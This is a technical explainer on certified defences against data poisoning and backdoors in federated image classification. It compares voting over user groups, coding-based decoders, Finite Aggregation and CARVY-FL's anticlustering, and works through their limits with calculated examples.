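Most models see a class in training only if enough users hold it. With random groups, the required share of users works out to about 29% for groups of two, 13% for groups of five and 6.7% for groups of ten. If fewer users hold the class, most models have never seen it, and the right answer can win only if those models split their votes among different wrong answers.

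With groups of ten drawn from 1,000 users, the vote tolerates at most 66 attackers, because 66 users reach just under half of the possible groups. The same threshold applies when only 66 users, all honest, hold a class. The simple schemes do not exclude these users, but the other groups can easily outvote them.

Better grouping can bring a fairly common class into more of the models, but any defence is limited in what it can certify for a rare class. If only k users hold examples of a class and all k maliciously withhold or relabel them, no other user can supply correctly labelled examples. A defence that learns only from the users' data therefore cannot certify correct answers for that class against k attackers, however it groups the users.

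### Errors that the models share

Voting improves accuracy when models make different mistakes. Some guarantees depend on this explicitly.

The limit that Chaudhari and colleagues derive for SafeNet, where each user trains a separate model, is an example. Let p be the highest error rate of any honest model. With k poisoned models out of M, the honest models make at most (M − k)p errors on average for a given input. In the worst case, all k poisoned models are wrong too. For the wrong votes to stay below half on average,

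k + (M − k)p < M/2

which rearranges to

k < M(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

With 20 models, the limit is about 8.9 poisoned owners when p is 0.1, 5.7 when p is 0.3, and zero when p is 0.5.

Even below this limit, the theorem guarantees only a minimum probability of a correct answer. With 20 models and p = 0.1, that minimum is 85% with five poisoned owners but 18% with eight, if we ignore the small chance that SafeNet's filter removes an honest model. The true probability may be higher.

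The theorem also assumes that the honest models' errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on an input does not make another's more likely. Gaps in the data break this assumption, because two models trained without any 7s, for example, will both misclassify every 7.

Suppose 20 honest models are each wrong on 30% of inputs. If their errors are independent, at least 11 of them are right on about 95% of inputs, so the vote is right on at least that share. If instead the same classes are missing from every model's training data, and those classes make up 30% of inputs, the vote is right on only 70%, which is no better than a single model.

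Chaudhari and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are common. They divided MNIST among 20 owners with moderately uneven data. A single owner's model was right on about 80% of test images, and the vote of all the models was right on about 89%. If the errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on more than 99%, so assuming independence overstates how much the vote helps. Missing data may not be the main cause of the shared errors, because some digits are hard for any model to read, and these models were simple linear classifiers with limits of their own.

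When owners' data differ greatly, the limit may not apply. An owner with data from only two of ten equally common classes trains a model that is wrong on at least about 80% of test inputs, well above the 50% error rate at which the formula reaches zero.

Chaudhari and colleagues answer that SafeNet "fails fast" in such cases. Training takes little computation, so the owners can measure the vote's accuracy on their pooled validation data and switch to another method if it is too low. However, the alternative they suggest is to train a single model on everybody's data inside the secure computation, where one owner's poisoned data can again plant a backdoor.

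The certificates for individual inputs use the models' actual votes, so they do not require the models' errors to be independent. If many models make the same mistake, the margin shrinks and the certificate becomes weaker.

### How much data the task needs

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off between data and protection. It proposes that the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate depends on how many clean examples the task requires.

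Suppose that a training set contains S examples, and that even the most efficient learning method needs s clean examples to classify a particular input reliably. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than S/s poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. With more poisoned examples than that, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution and can both add and remove examples can make the prediction no better than a random guess.

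Intuitively, if one example in every s is poisoned, a sample of s examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner may not get the clean sample it needs.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for some simplified tasks. In one, the inputs fall into separate clusters, one for each class, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. With ten times as many classes, the learner needs about ten times as many examples, and an attacker needs to poison only about a tenth as large a share of the training set. In another, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise each label. In a third, each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points.

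The conjecture supports simple voting when the data are even. If every disjoint group has the s examples it needs, there are about S/s groups, and the vote tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to S/s. Disjoint voting with the most efficient learning method would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the learning method would be the part left to improve.

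Wang and colleagues tested this by training on randomly altered copies of the images (data augmentation). On CIFAR-10, each model reached about the same accuracy as before with half the data, so the researchers could use twice as many groups. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could tolerate at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and that number more than tripled.

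The conjecture applies to each input separately, and some inputs need more data than others. Wang and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, so they do not expect all digits to be equally vulnerable.

It may also be too pessimistic about attacks that aim to cause errors everywhere. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that changing the predictions for different test inputs may require different poisoned examples, so one poisoned set may not be able to change them all. Certified accuracy is similarly conservative because it assumes the worst placement of attackers for each input separately.

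Wang and colleagues assume that clean examples are independent draws from one distribution, and they count poisoned examples rather than poisoned users. Neither fits federated learning with uneven data, where a single user may hold thousands of examples from only two classes.

The same reasoning applies loosely to users. If a good model needs data from s users, n users can form about n/s groups, which can withstand about n/(2s) attackers. In the five-type case, a random group needs about 20 users to include every type with reasonable certainty, so 100 users can form five groups and withstand two attackers.

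However, five users are enough to cover every type if the server can choose one user of each type. The same 100 users would then form 20 complete groups. If those groups trained accurate models, the vote could withstand nine attackers, the same number as when data is spread evenly across users.

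## Overlapping groups designed as a code

The server can train a model on more classes by choosing its users according to the data they hold, or by including more users. Qiao and colleagues use the second approach. They want each model to learn from as much data as possible, so they replace the majority vote, which limits that amount.

They can do this because a backdoor appears only in the models that the attacker's data reached. The server formed the groups, so it knows which combinations of models a few users could have corrupted. By comparing the models' outputs with those combinations, it can sometimes work out the right answer even when most of the models are wrong. Engineers use the same principle to send messages over noisy lines. They add redundancy in a fixed pattern, called a code, which a decoder uses to find and correct errors.

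The work has remained a preprint since January 2021. The dblp bibliography page *Ximing Qiao*, last updated in June 2024, lists no conference or journal version, and there appears to be no published replication. Qiao's doctoral thesis, *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning with Blackbox and Whitebox Methods* (2023), includes a defence based on a "backdoor detection code", and Qiao acknowledges that methods of this kind "require strong assumptions of the attack".

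### Six users and three models

Suppose six users are split into three pairs, A, B and C. With disjoint groups, the server trains one model on each pair, so each model learns from a third of the users. Qiao and colleagues also train three models, but each on two pairs. In the table, a 1 means the model trains on that pair's data.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
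| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each model now learns from two thirds of the users, but a single attacker in pair A corrupts both model 1 and model 2. Suppose the attacker's trigger makes a corrupted model output "0". Given an image of a 7 with the trigger on it, models 1 and 2 output "0" and model 3 outputs "7", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

The decoder compares two explanations. If the image is a 0, somebody must have corrupted only model 3. No single user could have done that, because every user's data go into two models. If the image is a 7, somebody must have corrupted models 1 and 2, which either user in pair A could have done. The decoder therefore answers "7".

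With this code, if all three models agree, their label is right, because one attacker cannot influence all three. If they split two to one, the minority label is right.

The rule works only if the trigger takes effect in every model trained on the attacker's data and always produces the same label. A vote over disjoint pairs needs neither assumption. In return for these assumptions, each model learns from 67% of the users, while any majority vote that withstands one attacker must keep this share below 50%.

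### The code matrix and three kinds of code

The table is a compact form of what Qiao and colleagues call a code matrix. The full matrix has one row for each model and one column for each user. Here it has six columns, and the two users in a pair have identical columns. Every grouping scheme has such a matrix. With disjoint groups, each column contains a single 1, while with random groups, each row contains 1s in r random positions.

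The Boolean sum of a set of attackers' columns in the matrix shows which models they can reach. It has a 1 in every row where at least one of the columns has a 1. If one attacker is in pair A and another is in pair B, their columns are 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, and the Boolean sum is 1, 1, 1. Together they corrupt all three models, so this code fails against two attackers.

Qiao and colleagues define three kinds of code by conditions on the sums of up to k columns:

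- In a detection code, no sum consists entirely of 1s. At least one model always stays clean, so its output differs from the corrupted models' and reveals the attack.
- A correction code meets that condition, and no two of its sums are exact opposites, with 1s wherever the other has 0s. If two sums were opposites, the same outputs could come from two different attacks with the true label and the attacker's label swapped.
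- A tracking code meets both conditions, and no two different sets of up to k attackers have the same sum. The outputs therefore also reveal who the attackers are.

Training a separate model on each of two users' data gives a detection code for one attacker. If one model outputs "0" and the other "7", the server can detect the attack but cannot identify the clean model. A third model, trained on both users' data, makes this possible. The attacker corrupts the third model whichever user they are, so when the first two models disagree, it outputs the attacker's label and the other label is correct.

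The same addition, one extra model trained on everybody's data, turns any detection code into a correction code. Qiao and colleagues therefore describe the overhead of correction as almost negligible once detection is possible.

These conditions assume two possible labels, but they also work with ten classes. If the clean models are accurate, the only labels that appear on an input with a trigger are the true label and the attacker's.

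The number k counts only attackers who share a trigger. If each attacker uses a different trigger, a code for one attacker is enough even when every user is malicious, because any triggered input then involves only one of them.

### The smallest codes

A model trained without any of the k attackers must leave out at least k users. So r can be at most n − k, and the smallest possible number of users for a given k and r is n = k + r.

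In this smallest case, no model can leave out more than k users. A set of k attackers then misses a model only if the model leaves out exactly those k users. Every possible set of k attackers therefore needs its own model, which gives the minimum that Qiao and colleagues prove for detection:

M ≥ C(k + r, k)

In the code that reaches this minimum, the server trains one model on each possible group of r users. Cao and colleagues usually had to sample from these groups, but with so few users the server can use them all.

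Qiao and colleagues build the matrix, written H(k, r), from smaller ones. Pick one user. The groups that include this user choose their other r − 1 members from the remaining k + r − 1 users. The groups that leave this user out choose all r members from the same remaining users. Therefore

H(k, r) = [ **1**  H(k, r − 1) ]
    [ **0**  H(k − 1, r) ]

where **1** and **0** stand for columns of 1s and 0s. The recursion stops when r = 1, where each user has a separate model, or when k = 0, where one model trains on everybody. For k = 2 and r = 2, it produces six models, one for each pair of four users:

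| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When r is greater than 1, the same code also corrects errors. Qiao and colleagues prove this by induction, but it can be shown more directly. Suppose the same outputs could result from an attack by either of two sets of users, X and Y, with the true and false labels swapped. Since every possible group has a model, some model is trained on data from both a member of X and a member of Y. That model would output one label if X attacked and the other if Y attacked, so its actual output rules out one of the two explanations.

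With r = 1, no group contains two users, so the argument fails. The code then needs the extra model trained on all users' data, for a total of k + 2 models.

Qiao and colleagues extend a small code to more users by duplicating its columns, which means dividing the users into equal blocks and treating each block as a single user. The code still works because k attackers can be in at most k blocks, and the number of models depends on the number of blocks, not users. When the users do not divide evenly, this method may need more models than necessary. They settle for duplication because finding the best code is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known.

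### Two codes for 12 users

Their experiments on correction use 12 users and two designed codes. The first, for k = 2 and r = 6, divides the users into four blocks of three. It follows the six-row matrix above, with blocks in place of users, so it trains six models, each on data from half of the users.

The second code, for k = 4 and r = 4, has six blocks of two users. Each of its 15 models learns from two blocks, or a third of the users.

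The next table compares these codes with the largest disjoint groups of equal size whose vote could withstand the same number of attackers. The last column covers the case where only two of the 12 users, chosen at random, hold examples of a particular class.

| Scheme | Attackers (k) | Users per model | Models | Models that never see the class, on average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint groups, vote | 2 | 2 | 6 | 68% |
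| Code, decoder | 2 | 6 | 6 | 23% |
| Disjoint groups, vote | 4 | 1 | 12 | 83% |
| Code, decoder | 4 | 4 | 15 | 42% |

With two attackers, the code needs no more models than the disjoint groups do, but each model trains on three times as many users. Most of the code's models therefore have examples of the rare class, while most models trained on disjoint groups have none.

The drawback is that attackers reach more of the models. The table below shows how many models output the true label and how many output the attacker's, assuming all the clean models are right and each attacker is in a different block.

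| Attackers | Six-model code: true label–attacker's label | 15-model code: true label–attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–3 | 10–5 |
| 2 | 1–5 | 6–9 |
| 3 | 0–6 | 3–12 |
| 4 | 0–6 | 1–14 |

The decoder can resolve the 3–3 split because the two sides combine blocks differently. Call the blocks A, B, C and D, and suppose the attacker is in A. The models trained on AB, AC and AD output the attacker's label, and those trained on BC, BD and CD output the true one. A single attacker in A could have corrupted exactly the first three models, but no single attacker could have corrupted exactly the other three, because an attacker in B, for example, would also reach the AB model.

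At the limit of what each code can tolerate, only one clean model remains, and the decoder has to accept its prediction over those of all the others. This is reasonable if clean models never make mistakes.

### Decoding when clean models make mistakes

Return to the three models trained on two pairs each, and suppose that each misclassifies 10% of clean inputs, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one of them is wrong is

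3 × 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 24%

The outputs therefore split two to one on nearly a quarter of clean inputs, as they would in an attack. Trusting the minority would give the wrong answer on all of these, so it would be right on at most about 76% of clean inputs, compared with 90% for a single model and 97% for a majority vote.

So Qiao and colleagues replace the exact rule with a decoder that weighs probabilities. It needs four things:

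- **Confusion matrices.** For each model, a table gives the share of each true class that the model assigns to each label. The server estimates these shares from clean, labelled validation data. In the experiments, it used 5,000 of the 10,000 test images for this and kept the rest to test the defence.
- **The prior probability A that an input is part of an attack.** Qiao and colleagues set it to 0.5.
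- **The success rate S.** This is the chance that the trigger takes effect in a model trained on an attacker's data, set to 0.99.
- **A distribution Q for the number of attackers.** The experiments gave zero, one, two and three attackers equal probability.

Let F_i(l, y) be the share of inputs from class l that model i labels as y, according to its confusion matrix. An explanation of the outputs consists of a true label l and, if there is an attack, a set of attackers x and a target label t. For a model that the attackers do not reach, the probability of its output y_i is F_i(l, y_i). For one that they do reach, it is

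S × [y_i = t] + (1 − S) × F_i(l, y_i)

where the bracket is 1 if the model outputs the target label and 0 otherwise. A trigger that fails to take effect leaves the model with its usual chances of being right or wrong.

To get the probability of all the outputs together, the decoder multiplies these numbers across the models. It then multiplies by the prior probability of that set of attackers, which is Q for the number of attackers divided by the number of possible sets of that size. Call the result p(x, t, l). The score for each possible true label is

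A × Σ p(x, t, l) + (1 − A) × c × Π F_i(l, y_i)

where c is the number of classes, the sum covers every possible set of attackers and every target, and the product covers all the models. The factor c appears because an attack must also have one particular target out of c. The decoder returns the label with the highest score.

Suppose that there are ten classes, that the three models' errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, and that any attack comes from one user. Models 1 and 2 output "4" and model 3 outputs "9". One explanation is that the image is a 9 and an attacker in pair A chose "4" as the target. The attacker has a one-in-three chance of being in that pair and a one-in-ten chance of choosing that target, which gives

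1/3 × 1/10 × 0.99² × 0.9 ≈ 0.029

The other main explanation is that nobody attacked, the image is a 4, and model 3 made a mistake:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1/9 = 0.009

If the prior probability of an attack is 50%, the first explanation is about three times as probable. When the decoder also includes all the less likely explanations, it gives "9" a probability of about 70% and "4" about 23%, so it returns "9".

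The answer depends on the prior. If A is below about 24%, the decoder returns "4" instead, and every attack of this kind succeeds. If A is higher, the decoder returns the minority label on every two-to-one split, including splits caused by ordinary model errors. With only three models at this error rate, the server has to give up either accuracy on clean inputs or protection against these attacks.

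Larger codes ease this conflict because an attack changes more outputs at once. In the six-model code, one attacker causes a 3–3 split. If clean models err independently on 10% of inputs, with their errors spread evenly across labels, three of them give the same wrong label on only about 0.02% of inputs.

However, two attackers cause a 5–1 split, and so does an ordinary mistake by one of the six models, which happens on about 35% of clean inputs. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that when clean models make mistakes, a code designed for two attackers can reliably handle only one. A defender who expects two attackers therefore needs a code designed for more than two.

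The theorems about codes assume that every clean model predicts correctly. A decoder that has to weigh probabilities gives a best guess based on assumed values of A, S and Q, without a certificate like those for majority votes. It also takes more computation than counting votes. With 12 users, ten classes and up to three attackers, the decoder evaluates about 30,000 combinations of attackers, target and true label for each input. The number of possible attacker sets grows roughly as n^k for n users and up to k attackers.

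### Honest gaps that look like attacks

The decoder multiplies probabilities as if the models' errors were independent given the true class. Overlapping groups make this assumption less realistic, because two models in the six-model code often share half of their users. A confusion matrix also records only the average error for each class, so it doesn't capture the errors that models share on hard images. The decoder can therefore underestimate how often several models make the same error without an attack, and wrongly attribute the error to one.

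Uneven data can produce errors that match the code's own pattern. Suppose only the users in block D of the six-model code hold 9s, and models trained without 9s usually label them "4". On a clean image of a 9, the AD, BD and CD models output "9", while AB, AC and BC output "4".

Suppose that one user in block D plants a backdoor with "9" as its target and puts the trigger on an image of a 4. The models output exactly the same labels as before, so a decoder that uses only those labels has to treat the two images alike and will get one of them wrong.

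The confusion matrices determine which one. If they show that AB, AC and BC each label about 90% of 9s as "4", a clean 9 is about 30 times as probable as an attack by one user, even when the prior is 0.5. The decoder therefore returns "9" for both images. It stays accurate on clean 9s, but a single attacker can turn 4s into 9s, although the code is designed to withstand two attackers. If the decoder used the exact rule instead of these matrices, it would stop the attack but misclassify every 9.

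This example is extreme because every user with data from the class is in one block. Spreading those users across blocks would let more models learn the class, but Qiao and colleagues' construction does not use information about which data each user holds. It relies on larger groups, which are less likely to be missing a class.

Unlike the simple schemes, this one requires a confusion matrix for each model. To estimate these matrices, the server needs enough clean, labelled examples of every class, including classes that few users hold.

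### Finding the attacker

The codes for 12 users can identify an attacker's block but not the attacker, because users in the same block have identical columns. A tracking code gives every user a different column.

For one attacker among six users, four models are enough:

| | Trains models |
|---|---|
| User 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| User 2 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| User 3 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| User 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| User 5 | 1 and 2 |
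| User 6 | 1 and 3 |

Suppose models 1 and 2 output "0" on some input, and models 3 and 4 output "7". User 5 is the only user who trains exactly models 1 and 2, and no user trains exactly models 3 and 4. If there is one attacker and the clean models are right, user 5 is the attacker and the true label is "7".

To handle several attackers, Qiao and colleagues borrow from group testing, a way to find a few infected people without testing everyone separately. A laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, which is positive if at least one of them is infected. If each person's samples go into a suitable combination of mixtures, the pattern of positive results identifies everyone infected, as long as their number doesn't exceed some maximum.

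In a tracking code, each model corresponds to a mixture in group testing, and a backdoor corresponds to the infection. Group testing already has matrices in which every set of up to k columns has a different Boolean sum. Qiao and colleagues place such a matrix below a correction code with the same k. The correction code identifies the true label, which reveals the corrupted models, and the group-testing matrix then identifies the users responsible. Each added model must also learn from at least r users.

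The example for eight users and two attackers has 11 models, four for correction and seven for tracking, and each model is trained on data from at least two users. In typical constructions, the number of tracking models grows in proportion to k² log n.

Tracking works only after somebody has used the trigger on an input. The server could then remove the suspected user and retrain the models. But with uneven data, an honest user who is one of the few with examples of a class can leave the same pattern as an attacker, and the server could remove the only source of that class. Qiao and colleagues tested tracking only on IID data, where this problem should not arise.

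### Overlapping groups that keep the vote

Overlap can also improve a defence that keeps the majority vote and a guarantee against any attack. The method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* starts from disjoint voting over training examples. Where that scheme would form G subsets, Finite Aggregation works as follows:

1. It hashes the examples into G × d smaller parts.
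2. It copies each part into d different training sets according to a fixed plan, so that each training set contains d parts.
3. It trains G × d models, one on each training set, and chooses the label with the most votes.

Each model still learns from 1/G of the data on average, and each example is still used to train 1/G of the models. With d = 1, this is the original disjoint scheme. As d grows, the scheme approaches a random one in which every example has a 1/G chance of entering each training set, but this scheme's certificate has no sampling error.

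The improvement comes from a more precise count of the damage a poisoned example can do. The disjoint certificate assumes every poisoned example reduces the margin by two. In Finite Aggregation, each example reaches d known models, and the defender can check how those models voted.

Let y be the leading class and z a rival. If a model that voted for y switches to z, the margin falls by two. If a model that voted for a third class switches to z, it falls by one. A model that already voted for z cannot do any further damage. Adding these losses over the d models that use a part gives the most that a poisoned example in that part can take from the margin. The answer withstands k poisoned examples if

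v_y − v_z − t ≥ the sum of the k largest losses

where t is the tie correction from the disjoint scheme, and the condition has to hold for every rival z.

Suppose six disjoint models classify a photograph of a cat. Three vote for "cat", and "dog", "deer" and "bird" get one vote each. One poisoned example can switch a vote from "cat" to "dog" and create a 2–2 tie. With d = 2, there are 12 models, and the same proportions give "cat" six votes and the others two each. If no part feeds two models that both voted for "cat", one poisoned example can take at most one vote from "cat" and add two to "dog", so "cat" still wins, 5–4 at worst.

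Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB confirmed a modest advantage. The share of test images with a certified correct answer rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with G = 50, the share certified against ten poisoned examples rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The best MNIST result required 38,400 models instead of 1,200.

The fixed plan avoids the weak certificates that were one reason Nakada and colleagues set random groups aside, but it still requires training many models.

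The certificate would also work for whole users if the server hashed user IDs instead of examples. The more precise count might help most with uneven data, because it doesn't help when all the models agree and helps more when they vote for different classes. However, each model would still learn from only 1/G of the users, so it would lack as many classes as before. In the CIFAR-10 tests with G = 50, single models averaged about 56% accuracy both with and without overlap.

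## Disjoint groups mixed by data type

Qiao and colleagues bring more classes into each model by adding users. Nakada and colleagues instead keep the groups small and disjoint, and choose more carefully which users to group together. In the class-disjoint example, their method, CARVY-FL, puts one user of each of the five types into every group of five. It keeps FLCert's vote and certificate.

To form such groups, the server has to find out what kind of data each user holds without seeing the data. It then has to train a good model on five users who have no classes in common.

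### Why grouping similar users fails

*Modular Federated Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the usual remedy for uneven data as finding users with similar data and grouping them, which is the opposite of mixing data types. Studies cited in *Proximity-based Self-Federated Learning* (2024) report that averaging models within a cluster of similar users improves them, while averaging across clusters lowers accuracy. *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* (2026) measures the distance between users' class distributions to avoid mixing dissimilar users.

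This works well if each user only needs the model from its own cluster. A user whose data consist of 0s and 1s gets a model that is good at telling them apart. But in a vote, every model has to classify every input, including inputs from classes missing from its training data.

Suppose the server splits the 100 users into 20 groups of five, with only one type in each group. Each type then has four models, and each model outputs only the two digits it was trained on. Even if every model classifies those two digits perfectly, an image of a 7 gets four correct votes and 16 wrong ones.

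If the four models of each type agree, five different digits get four votes each. The tie goes to the smallest digit, which is always a 0 or a 1, so the vote is right on only 20% of images. In Nakada and colleagues' MNIST test with 50 training images per user, this kind of grouping was right on about 27% of images with no attackers, even though they gave the server the users' true types.

At best, the models of each wrong type split two against two, and "7" wins by four votes to two. One attacker can then switch a vote from "7" to "1", which creates a 3–3 tie that "1" wins. The same happens for every digit from 2 to 9. Only images of 0s and 1s can have a certificate, and that certificate covers only one attacker.

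As in the earlier example of a 2 that looks like a 1, no model has learned to distinguish digits held by different types of users, and more training within the same groups would not help.

### Anticlustering

Anticlustering is the opposite of clustering. *A Fast and Effective Method for Euclidean Anticlustering* (Baumann, Goldschmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as dividing objects into equal-sized groups whose members are as different from one another as possible, so that each group represents the whole set. The paper traces the most common version to Späth (1986). Psychologists use anticlustering to form comparable groups of participants, and biomedical researchers use it to spread patients' samples evenly across laboratory batches.

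In this version, each object i has a list of features x_i, and the aim is to maximise the total squared distance between members of the same group:

W = Σ (over groups) Σ (over pairs i, j in the group) ‖x_i − x_j‖²

Maximising differences within groups makes the groups resemble one another. The total spread of the objects around their overall average is fixed, and it is the sum of the spread within groups and the spread between the groups' averages. When the groups are equal in size, increasing the spread within them therefore brings their averages closer together.

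For the five types of user, let the features be the share of each class in a user's data. A user with 0s and 1s has the features 0.5, 0.5, and then all zeros. Two users of the same type are at distance zero, and two of different types are at a squared distance of 4 × 0.5² = 1. W is therefore the number of pairs of users who are in the same group but have different types. A group of five users of the same type scores zero, a random group averages about 8.1, and a group with one user of each type scores ten, the maximum.

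Finding the best division is NP-hard in general, and exact methods can handle only about 100 objects. It is easy when the objects fall into a few clear types of equal size, because the server can form each group by taking one object of each type.

Baumann and colleagues also found that random division gets worse as groups get smaller. Voting defences have the same problem because they need many small groups to withstand many attackers.

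### From one round of updates to a vote

CARVY-FL has four steps:

1. Every user trains the same initial model for one epoch, meaning one pass through its data, and sends the server its update. The server sorts the updates into clusters, which serve as its estimate of the users' types.
2. The server forms groups by taking one user from each cluster.
3. Each group trains its own model.
4. The group models vote, and ties go to the class with the smallest index.

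The first step works because a user's update reflects the classes they hold. An untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%. Training then adjusts the model's baseline score for each class according to the gap between the class's share of the user's data and the share the model predicts. For a user with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, this gap is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for each of those digits and −0.1 for each of the others, so the first adjustment raises two scores and lowers eight. All users of this type make the same adjustment, while users of another type raise a different pair.

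A full update contains one number for every parameter in the model, which is too many to cluster easily, so the server first applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the updates differ most. It keeps 20 of these directions and describes each user with 20 numbers.

The server then runs X-means, a clustering method that also estimates the number of clusters. X-means starts with a few clusters and splits a cluster in two when the split fits the data sufficiently better. The server therefore does not need to know in advance that there are five types. Users never send it their data or class counts, but it does see each user's individual update.

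To form the groups, the server shuffles each cluster, then makes one group at a time by taking one user from every cluster that still has any, until no users are left. The number of groups therefore equals the size of the largest cluster. For example, five clusters of 20 users produce 20 groups of five.

This rule works less well when the types differ in size. Suppose one type has 40 users and the other four have 15 each. The first 15 groups contain all five types, but the remaining 25 contain one user each, all from the largest type. Only 15 of the 40 models are then trained on the smaller types' digits, so the other 25 can outvote them.

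The server could instead form 15 groups and share out the extra users, so that every group has two or three users of the largest type and one of each other type. If all 15 models were accurate, the vote would withstand seven attackers. Baumann and colleagues describe a version of anticlustering with categories that requires this balance, allowing the number of objects from any category to differ by at most one between groups. Nakada and colleagues test only types of equal size, so the problem does not arise in their experiments.

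Clustering errors can cause a similar problem. If X-means merged two of the five types completely, the largest cluster would have 40 users. The server would form 20 groups of four and 20 groups of one, and each type would appear in only half of the groups. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, X-means partly merged types in one of ten trials with 50 examples per user and in one of ten with 500. The server formed 25 groups each time.

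### Restoring the vote margin

With 20 correctly mixed groups, every model has examples of all ten digits. The table compares calculated figures for the three ways of dividing the same 100 users into groups of five. For random groups, the calculation uses the earlier assumption that models without examples of a digit all vote for the same wrong digit. For mixed groups, it assumes that every model is right.

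| Grouping | Digits each model has seen | Models that have seen a given digit | Models that have seen two given digits of different types | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 7 on average | 13.6 of 20 | 8.7 of 20 | 3 |
| Similar users together | 2 | 4 of 20 | None | At most 1 for 0s and 1s, none for other digits |
| One user of each type | 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 |

Mixing removes the accuracy loss caused by missing classes, and each attacker still affects only one model. In the MNIST test with 50 images per user, certified accuracy stayed above 60% with up to nine attackers, which is consistent with the calculated limit.

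The server cannot use many more groups without losing this benefit. With only 20 users of each type, no digit can appear in more than 20 disjoint groups. With 50 groups, at least 30 of the models would be trained on no examples of a given digit.

Mixing data types within groups also makes the results depend less on chance. Nakada and colleagues cite FLCert for the claim that random grouping makes certified accuracy unstable, but in that paper Cao and colleagues found little variation when they repeated their MNIST experiment with 50 different seeds for the hash function and the training. They used 1,000 users, 500 groups and moderately uneven data, and chance differences between groups tend to even out over so many votes. Nakada and colleagues' own experiments, with 20 groups and class-disjoint data, are better evidence of instability. In those, random grouping had a standard deviation of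 around ten percentage points at four attackers.

### Small groups and diverging updates

Mixing does not give each model more data. With 20 groups, each model still learns from 5% of the users, compared with a third or a half in Qiao and colleagues' two codes for 12 users. If each user has 50 images, a group of five users has 250, or 25 of each digit, and all 25 images of a digit come from the same user.

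Having only one user of each type in a group does little harm in the experiments, because users of the same type hold images from the same collection. Real users also differ in handwriting or camera, so a model trained on only one person's 7s may do badly on other people's. The server could instead use ten groups with two users of each type, but the vote would then withstand only four attackers.

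Mixing also makes training harder because it increases client drift, the tendency of local training to pull the shared model towards each user's own classes. Grouping similar users reduces drift, but a group with one user of each type has as much as possible, because no two of its members share a class. CARVY-FL relies on SCAFFOLD to counter this drift.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, explain that drift arises because local training moves each user's model towards the parameters that best fit that user's data. The server's average then moves towards the average of these individual optima, which may differ from the best parameters for all users together.

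Suppose two users jointly train a model with one parameter, w. The first user's loss, which measures the model's error on that user's data, is w², so its best value is 0. The second user's loss is 3(w − 4)², so its best value is 4. Their combined loss is lowest at w = 3. But if both users train until their own loss stops falling, they send back 0 and 4, which average to 2. More rounds would not help, because the users would send back 0 and 4 every time.

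SCAFFOLD gives each user a correction based on earlier updates. User i keeps an estimate c_i of its own gradient, which is the slope of its loss, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. At each training step, the user replaces its gradient g_i with

g_i − c_i + c

This removes the part of the step that is specific to the user and adds the average for the group. In the example, the gradients at w = 3 are 6 for the first user and −6 for the second. Once the estimates match these values, c and both corrected gradients are zero, so neither user moves away from the best joint value. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as one that makes all users converge to the same optimum.

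Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on EMNIST, with the images sorted by label and divided among 100 users. With one local epoch per round, as in CARVY-FL, SCAFFOLD took 77 rounds to train a simple linear classifier to 50% accuracy, and FedAvg took 258. With 20 epochs per round, SCAFFOLD took 266 rounds, while FedAvg had not reached 50% after 1,000.

The difference in final accuracy was smaller. After 1,000 rounds with five epochs each, a small neural network reached 80.1% with SCAFFOLD and 78.7% with FedAvg. Karimireddy and colleagues call these results preliminary, so the evidence that SCAFFOLD saves rounds is stronger. *Federated learning for remote IoT over LPWAN* (2026) also uses SCAFFOLD to save rounds, in a system for monitoring structures where each user holds only one class.

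Mixed groups also help SCAFFOLD, because the average gradient c then reflects all ten digits. Nakada and colleagues trained their baselines with SCAFFOLD too, so SCAFFOLD alone does not explain CARVY-FL's advantage over random grouping. The comparison does not show how well mixed groups would do with plain FedAvg.

### Where the certificate applies

The proof for disjoint groups still applies because it does not depend on why the server grouped particular users. It requires each user to belong to one group and the groups to stay the same when some users turn malicious.

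CARVY-FL's training step keeps the groups separate. Each group has its own model and SCAFFOLD estimates, and it stops training when its members' average validation accuracy stops improving. A malicious user can therefore ruin its own group's model but cannot affect another group's during this step.

The certificate takes the groups as fixed, however, and CARVY-FL forms them from updates that users send, which a malicious user could falsify.

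The method also assumes that the server follows the protocol honestly, and it requires every user to take part in every round. Federated learning usually allows some users to be absent. If a group has one user of each type, the group trains without two classes in any round that a user misses.

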